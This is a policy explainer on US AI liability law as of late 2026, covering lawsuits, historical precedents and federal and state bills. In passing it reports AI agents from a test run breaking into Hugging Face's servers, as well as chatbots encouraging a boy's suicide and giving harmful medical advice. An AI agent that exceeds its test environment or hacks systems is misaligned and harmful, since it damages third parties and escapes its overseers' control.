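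Nonprofits and public officials can bring some of the cases that don't pay. LASST and California's attorney general sued over the Hugging Face break-in without seeking compensation for the victim. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, describes a Hawaii resident's request that a federal court keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it had adequate safety measures. But public officials may accept money instead of reform when a private firm works for a share of the recovery. The proposed settlement that could earn Norton Rose Fulbright $371 million did not require Google to change its business practices.

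### Do settlements make policy without a vote?

In 1997 the tobacco companies and state attorneys general agreed on a national settlement that needed Congress's approval. The Senate blocked the bill in June 1998. Five months later, the attorneys general of 46 states made a narrower deal that did not need Congress. It banned cigarette billboards and cartoon characters in advertisements, and the largest manufacturers immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack. In effect, smokers were paying a new tax that no legislature had voted for. Arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who had represented Florida, Mississippi and Texas, which had settled separately.

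In 2000 Robert Reich, Bill Clinton's former labor secretary, complained that suing tobacco companies and gun makers to get what Congress would not pass bypassed democracy. His objection also applies to AI. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states want restrictions on testing advanced models and fines of up to $50,000 per violation. According to the Iowa Attorney General, fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to pause the kind of tests that had led to it until the company could run them safely. If the attorneys general won such restrictions in a settlement, a few officials and company lawyers would have set national policy in private.

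States could also end up with conflicting rules. Bernard and Hendrix point out that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI. The company mostly offers the same models everywhere, so it might have to follow the strictest court's order in every state, including those whose voters would have preferred a different rule.

Defenders can reply that voters elect most state attorneys general, and that legislators can override court decisions they dislike. Congress did so for guns in 2005, when it blocked most suits against manufacturers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Defenders can add that while legislators are stalled, companies will often set the policy if courts don't. This is a good reply when a court applies an existing duty to a past injury, but a weaker one when a settlement controls future research, because a legislature would normally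 hold hearings and listen to people outside the case first.

### What can lawsuits do that legislators have not?

Lawsuits can give AI companies a reason to prevent harm before legislators agree on any rules. Journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in the online magazine The Argument that if AI companies are liable when their models help people commit crimes or talk people into scams, the companies will probably "work quite hard" to prevent it. She would let people sue when a model does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

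Several readers liked the principle but doubted the method. One called it "regulation-by-casino" and worried that companies would turn to business customers and neglect the public. Another asked how to stop companies from refusing medical questions altogether. A third pointed out that someone who tells a friend to bet everything on black isn't liable when the ball lands on red. Piper's test can handle that example, since giving bad gambling advice isn't normally a crime. It is less useful for honest medical mistakes, which are seldom criminal but can do far more harm.

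Lawsuits can also uncover facts. The best-known example is tobacco, though discovery was not the only way the facts came out. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, leaked the Brown & Williamson papers that became public in 1994. The company's lawyers had employed him to sort its documents in preparation for lawsuits, and he secretly copied thousands of pages.

Discovery in Minnesota's lawsuit then produced far more internal documents. The state sued the tobacco industry in 1994 with the help of a private firm working on contingency, and the firm fought for years to obtain more than 30 million pages. When the state settled in 1998 for about $6 billion, it insisted that the companies keep the documents open to the public, and researchers still use them. Individual smokers had struggled to pay for litigation like this. In *Cipollone v. Liggett*, a smoker's widower won $400,000 in 1988, but an appeals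 court threw out the award. After the widower died, his son took over the case and dropped it in 1992.

The Minnesota case supports giving trial lawyers a substantial role when a company is hiding what it knows and the state can't afford to find out alone. But the public benefited because the state insisted on publishing the evidence. Many private settlements keep evidence secret, even when it might warn other users.

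### What happened to vaccine makers?

The strongest example for critics of litigation is the whooping cough vaccine. American suits over it rose from one in 1979 to 219 in 1985. Many parents believed the vaccine had given their children permanent brain damage, a fear that a 1982 television documentary helped spread. Most manufacturers left the market. In December 1984, supplies were so short that health officials told doctors to postpone some children's later doses. The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, and one manufacturer said $8 of that was to cover its liability.

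Later research supported the manufacturers' case. A 2006 study examined fourteen people whose brain damage had been blamed on the vaccine and found that eleven had mutations linked to a severe genetic epilepsy. Juries in the 1980s could not have known this. The suits threatened the supply of a vaccine that prevented far more harm than it caused. Suits over wrong medical answers might similarly lead AI companies to withhold useful answers.

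Congress responded in 1986 by limiting lawsuits against manufacturers and creating a no-fault fund for people with recognized vaccine injuries. The fund usually pays their lawyers too, even if a reasonable claim fails. It has awarded more than $5 billion, and is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had to approve every vaccine before sale. An AI law that ended lawsuits without creating a fund or a regulator would copy only the part that helps manufacturers.

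It is hard to say whether the lawsuits made vaccines safer. They added to the pressure for a vaccine with fewer side effects, but Japan had already introduced one in 1981. The United States did not license one for infants until 1996, long after the 1986 act had removed most of the legal threat.

### Did limiting lawsuits revive small aircraft?

American manufacturers' deliveries of small aircraft and business planes fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits for much of the collapse. A plane can fly for decades, so a manufacturer could be sued over one it had sold in the 1950s, which several owners had since repaired and modified. Beech Aircraft said it spent an average of $530,000 on each of 203 cases from the mid-1980s, although crash investigators had found no defect in the design or manufacture of any of the planes. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes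 in 1986.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most suits against manufacturers over planes more than eighteen years old. Cessna then resumed making small planes, as it had promised, and the industry's deliveries reached about 2,800 in 2000. This suggests that liability had been holding the industry back. But deliveries never came close to their 1978 level, so lawsuits can't explain the whole decline. Fuel and loans had also become expensive, and buyers could choose from a large stock of used planes.

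Helland and Tabarrok found that planes had fewer accidents after passing the age limit, which suggests that safety did not suffer. That history supports R Street's claim that small aircraft manufacturing is among the industries that litigation damaged.

But the act's exceptions support the readers who disagreed with Ball. A person who was not aboard the plane can still sue, no matter how old the plane is. So can a victim who shows that the manufacturer knowingly hid certain safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration, which must also approve aircraft designs. The act therefore limits only the claims of people who had chosen to fly. A similar law for AI could restrict some customers' claims without affecting someone like the owner of a hacked computer.

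### Can a lawsuit punish companies for slowing down?

Trial lawyers also have clients who want AI to advance faster. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement among AI companies to delay better models might count. Successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses plus legal fees. If a delay cost 50 million subscribers $2 each in lost improvements, the companies would owe $300 million in damages. A trial lawyer could find such a case at least as attractive as one over a serious injury.

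The subscribers must first show that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that parallel behavior by competitors is not enough, because each may have acted for its own reasons. Several executives saying that a slowdown would be wise doesn't amount to an agreement, and asking the government to impose a slowdown is generally protected. The claim would be stronger if one company had offered to pause on condition that its rivals did the same, and they had accepted.

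If there was an agreement, concern for safety might not make it legal under antitrust law. A society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Companies can also misuse cooperation on public problems. In 1969 the government accused the big American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay the controls. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

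A company can legally pause on its own, as OpenAI did in September, but one that fears losing ground to its rivals may be willing to pause only if they do too. The companies' leaders disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Even a weak antitrust suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a joint pause. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but private plaintiffs could still sue, so companies that want full protection would need an act of Congress.

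## What liability rules have legislators enacted and proposed?

Congress has passed no general law on who pays when AI injures someone, so most claims against frontier developers still depend on each state's ordinary tort law. Some bills would give victims new claims or make old ones easier to prove. Others would protect developers from lawsuits, usually if they take certain precautions. Several states have also imposed safety duties on developers but left enforcement to officials.

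The Trump administration says it favors liability under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing law works better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak and that few precedents show how careful a developer must be.

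The White House's own March 2026 legislative framework also limits that support. As The Fulcrum summarizes it, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. Such a rule could defeat the claims of the Tumbler Ridge families, whose relatives a ChatGPT user killed. It would not affect a claim by Hugging Face, because nobody had misused the agents that attacked it.

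### Which measures make it easier to sue?

California has enacted two liability rules. AB 316 bars the defense that an AI acted on its own. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The $1,000 minimum makes small claims worth a lawyer's time, since 5,000 users each injured by one violation would together be entitled to at least $5 million.

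#### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill would treat AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim. Its main terms appear in a summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*:

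- Developers could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product.
- Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court.
- A deployer, meaning a business that uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.
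- If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover from the deployer, which could then seek repayment from the developer.
- Companies could not enforce contract terms that waived these rights or unreasonably limited their liability.
- Victims would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

Under the bill, the woman in the painkiller case would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is a product. She might still have to show that the company was careless, because the bill makes developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care (Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). A plaintiff who challenged a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to propose a safer one, and a court could sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself (Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability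 Claims Against AI Developers*). Both rules would help the parents of a boy whose homework chatbot encouraged him to die, since they might not know how engineers should have retrained it.

The bill defines AI systems and developers very broadly. An AI system includes any software that makes predictions or recommendations using "statistical or symbolic models", which could cover a spam filter. A developer includes someone who builds a system for their own commercial use, so the bill might cover a model that a company was only testing. Ordinary product liability usually doesn't cover such a model.

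The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury. Developers could fairly complain that they can't redesign a model they released in 2024. But the bill would let a family whose child had already died use the new claim, which they couldn't do if it applied only to later injuries.

The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. Ordinary negligence claims would therefore survive. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' lobby, endorses the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025)), and neither house has passed it.

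Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar rules in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft released in March 2026. The draft would let victims sue for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and it expressly covers financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological anguish, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq. Covering these harms would fill some of the gaps Ramakrishnan identifies, such as fraud by a sales agent. The draft would also preempt some state AI rules while letting states offer greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).

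#### Bills about AI agents

The break-ins by AI agents led to more proposals. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

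Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not need to find out what OpenAI's engineers knew or what a careful developer would have done. Gabriel Weil, who has long argued for strict liability, told Bloomberg that an agent can now do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable. But Hugging Face's losses were mostly financial, so the types of loss that the CLAIM Act covered would matter to it as much as the standard of care. Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability, that developers receive only part of the benefit of their models, also applies. Trahan has published the act only as a discussion draft.

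A week earlier, Hawley had chaired a Senate hearing on AI agents that hack. Senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told them that state tort law was flexible enough to handle new technology, but that hacking laws often require proof of intent. He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

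The day after the hearing, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the less strict AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to install reasonable safeguards. Hawley had earlier described the planned test for developers as reckless design, which is harder for a plaintiff to prove, so the bill's exact wording matters.

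If Congress lifted the hacking law's ban on suits for negligent software design, Hugging Face could seek compensation under the law's broader rules. It would have a much better chance of recovering the hypothetical $3 million it spent checking untouched servers.

Murphy says executives could go to prison. Imprisoning someone who should have known about a danger but didn't would be unusual, because serious crimes normally require a guilty state of mind. American law makes some exceptions for people who run companies. For example, the president of a supermarket chain was convicted over rats in a food warehouse, although he had left the problem to his subordinates, and was fined $250 but not imprisoned. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

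Roll Call reports that most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China than about liability. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the Hawley-Murphy bill as introduced, but Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, said only that the senators had announced it. Congress has not passed the bill.

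These proposals would affect a careful company differently. Suppose OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and its agents had broken into Hugging Face anyway. OpenAI would probably owe nothing under existing negligence law or the Hawley-Murphy bill, but would have to pay under the CLAIM Act. If OpenAI had skipped an obvious and cheap safeguard, it could be liable under all three.

### Which laws set duties that victims can't enforce?

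California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that public officials enforce. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or twenty-four hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

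New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a stricter version, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such ban. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits.

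None of these laws gives an injured person a new claim for damages, but they may strengthen an existing negligence claim. A company's own safety rules don't normally determine how careful it must be. SB 53 changes their legal effect by requiring large developers to comply with the safety plans they publish. A developer would therefore violate the statute if it switched off a monitor that its plan says will stop any agent that leaves a test environment.

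California presumes that defendants who break safety laws were negligent, but this probably would not help Hugging Face, whose losses were too small to count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The presumption would be much more useful to the victims of an attack that destroyed $2 billion of property. New York courts go further and treat the breach of a suitable safety statute as negligence itself, while Illinois courts treat it as evidence of negligence, which the company can rebut. Under the RAISE Act, a victim can't sue over the violation alone, but that doesn't necessarily stop a victim with an ordinary negligence claim from telling the jury about it.

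Incident reports could help prove when a company learned of a danger. California exempts these reports from public records requests, but a plaintiff can still ask the company for them in discovery. An Illinois audit that identified a serious weakness would be even better evidence if the developer didn't fix the weakness and somebody later exploited it.

### Why did California's SB 1047 fail?

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a much more contentious bill by Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test for dangerous abilities, keep the means to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

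An earlier version of SB 1047 required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Wiener changed this to reasonable care after Anthropic proposed amendments. He also removed a plan for a new state agency and limited penalties for unsafe conduct mostly to cases where someone had already been harmed or was in imminent danger. The state attorney general would have enforced the duty, so the bill gave injured people no new claim.

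OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Opponents said that nobody could reliably predict what a model might do, and that developers would stop publishing their weights if they were held responsible for other people's modifications. Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pointed out that negligence law already required reasonable care. Anthropic eventually said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

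The supporters were right about negligence law, which applies to developers of every size. But it requires a victim to prove that carelessness caused an injury, and SB 1047 would have added to it by letting the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous violation before anyone was injured. The opponents' concern about published model weights was also reasonable, although a court judging reasonable care could consider the benefits of publication.

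Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered the most expensive models even when people used them for harmless tasks, and left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Like SB 1047, SB 53 calls for a written safety plan, but it omits the earlier bill's general duty of reasonable care.

### Which measures would protect developers from lawsuits?

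Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes safe-harbour immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for independent audits and disclosure. In principle, companies become more open because they no longer fear that plaintiffs will use what they reveal against them.

Suppose a chatbot does $60 million of harm, but victims can prove only a fifth of it, so the company expects to pay $12 million. An audit and the repairs it recommends would cost $10 million and halve the harm. Without a safe harbour, they would save the company only $6 million in damages, so it would not pay for them. If the audit gave it complete immunity, the company would save $12 million in damages and go ahead. Victims would receive nothing, but their uncompensated harm would fall from $48 million to $30 million. If a lenient auditor charged $1 million and found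 nothing to repair, the company would be $11 million better off, and victims would lose their $12 million with no reduction in harm.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, supported it. The state would have approved private organizations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have had an advantage in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, at its mildest a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The bill depended on good certifiers. They might have been lenient because they would have competed for developers' business, although the state could have withdrawn its approval. The bill stalled in the state Senate in 2025 and does not appear to have become law since.

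Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the narrower federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from liability when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses its model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the model's design and known weaknesses. A developer that was reckless or deliberately misbehaved would not be immune.

Under the RISE Act, which Congress has not passed, if a doctor had relied on the chatbot to prescribe the painkiller, the injured woman could sue the doctor but not a developer that met the act's conditions and was at worst careless. If she had asked the chatbot herself, the act would not affect her claim. This distinction makes some sense when the doctor can check the answer, but less when the model draws on more medical knowledge than the doctor has, or when the same fault causes thousands of doctors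 to make the same mistake.

The proposal most generous to developers was Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability when their models contributed to disasters, such as those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports, and it could not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. *WIRED* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill does not appear to have passed, and Illinois enacted SB 315 that summer.

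Under SB 3444, a careless developer might have had to pay for ten deaths but not for a hundred. A developer with $1 trillion could pay for a $2 billion accident, so the bill would have removed liability in cases where it could still deter carelessness and compensate victims. Its supporters could argue that damages on that scale would bankrupt the developer anyway, but that would be true only of developers with fewer assets.

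SB 813, the RISE Act and SB 3444 would all affect common-law (judge-developed) claims such as negligence. They go further than a bill that stops states from regulating AI but leaves injured people free to sue.

### Would federal preemption end negligence claims?

The Great American AI Act is mainly a bill of the latter kind. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the bill would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use or deployment. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violating its safety rules. They would also have to report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori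 Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)).

Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the loss of state powers a "generational mistake". The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press. Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee (ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*).

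The quoted wording would probably not affect ordinary tort claims. The duty of reasonable care applies to barge owners and gas companies as well as to AI developers, so it does not specifically regulate the development of AI. A state statute that made only frontier developers strictly liable would be at greater risk, though the state could reply that the statute deals with injuries rather than development.

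The US Supreme Court has interpreted similar phrases differently depending on their wording. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) involved a patient whose catheter ruptured during a heart procedure. Federal law barred states from adding safety "requirements" for approved medical devices, and the court held that this blocked his negligence and strict liability claims. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued after a boat's propeller killed his wife. Federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety, and the court held that this did not cover his common-law claims.

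Federal law can also block a lawsuit that conflicts with its purpose, even if Congress has not expressly said so. In the 1980s, federal regulators let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. Alexis Geier, who was injured in a Honda without an airbag, argued that the car should have had one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected her claim 5–4 because it would have taken away the choice that regulators meant to give carmakers.

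If a federal agency reviewed a frontier model and cleared it for release, the developer would probably make a similar argument. Victims could cite *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court let a musician sue after she lost her arm because of an injected drug, even though the government had approved the drug's warning label. The outcome would depend partly on whether the agency had set a minimum standard or deliberately struck a balance that courts must respect. Congress could avoid years of argument by clearly preserving state tort claims in the statute.

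### What is the Senate's proposed duty of care?

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a federal duty of care for developers of the most advanced AI models. Two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The duty would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

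Under a proposal US senators were considering, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products (Rozen (2026), *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, though the company could challenge this in federal court. They had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed over who should run the safety tests (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

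This duty shares only its name and its reliance on reasonableness with the duty in negligence law. An injured person enforces the ordinary duty after an accident and has to prove that carelessness caused a loss. The secretary could act before anyone was hurt, for example by telling a developer to improve the security of a dangerous model that nobody had yet stolen.

The secretary works for the president and might also do nothing rather than delay an American company's model, whereas an injured person can sue even a company that the president likes. The duty would cover only catastrophic risks, so it would not help the woman in the painkiller case, and government penalties would not pay anyone's hospital bills. Whatever the secretary's staff learned might also stay secret, while a trial is normally public.

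The two duties could work together. If the secretary found that a company had ignored a dangerous fault, people harmed by that fault could try to use the finding as evidence of negligence. If the secretary approved the company's precautions, the company would show jurors the approval. A regulator's approval does not normally prove that a company was careful, but it would strongly influence jurors who know little about AI.

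The negotiators also discussed stopping states from enforcing laws on certain risks, including the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. If that preemption covered negligence claims, people injured by such a weapon could not recover damages from a careless developer, even if the secretary had never investigated the developer. They could still sue if the preemption covered only statutes such as SB 53.

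In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked that states keep their power to go further. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign the bill. At the end of the month, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Neither a commerce secretary nor an injured person can enforce a moral commitment, but a plaintiff could show it to a jury as evidence of what the company had promised.

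The following table compares the main proposals and laws as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Who can sue | What they must show | Protection for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Victims, state and US attorneys general | A defect, a failure to warn or a broken warranty | Often a reasonable care standard | In Senate committee |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties harmed by agents | Harm by an agent, even if the developer was careful | Reasonable care is no defense | House discussion draft |
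| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking victims and prosecutors | For developers, no reasonable safeguards against hacking they should have expected | Reasonable safeguards | Announced October 2026 |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | A broken duty to plan, report or comply | No new claim for victims | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | A broken duty to plan or report | No new claim for victims | In force from January 2027 |
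| Illinois SB 315 | State officials | A broken duty, including audits from 2028 | No new claim for victims | In force from January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Victims, under existing law | Carelessness, despite certification | A legal advantage for certified models | Stalled in 2025 |
| RISE Act | Clients of professionals | Recklessness or deliberate misconduct | Immunity in return for disclosure | Not passed |
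| Illinois SB 3444 | Victims of disasters | Intent or recklessness, if the developer published reports | Immunity for careless developers | Apparently not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Federal and state officials | A broken safety rule | Three-year preemption of some state laws | House discussion draft |
| Senate duty of care | Commerce secretary enforces | No reasonable steps against catastrophe | Court review and some preemption | No text by mid-September |

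### What changes in January 2027?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Any bill the present Congress has not passed then expires and must be reintroduced. Durbin and Lummis, the chief sponsors of the AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act, are retiring from the Senate, so each bill will need a new chief sponsor.

The majority party chairs the committees and largely decides which bills get a hearing or a vote. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell is the leading Democrat. Cantwell wants experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. She published a framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day Trahan released the CLAIM Act (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Trahan's draft has a better chance of a hearing in a Democratic House. Hawley will lose the power to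 call hearings as a chairman, but Democrats will still need Republicans like him, because most bills need sixty votes in the Senate.

Broad preemption becomes less likely, since much of the opposition to it came from Democrats. It may still be part of a bargain, because a developer that sells the same model in fifty states might accept a federal duty of care, or even a new claim for victims, if Congress replaced the states' rules with a single standard. Democrats don't agree on whether that would be a good trade, since Trahan combined preemption with new duties in the Great American AI Act.

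Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses, but state legislatures don't need his signature. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has written a bill for them that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Another of its bills would classify frontier models as products and let victims recover damages from any company that helped cause the harm. A state could enact either bill while Congress was still debating preemption.
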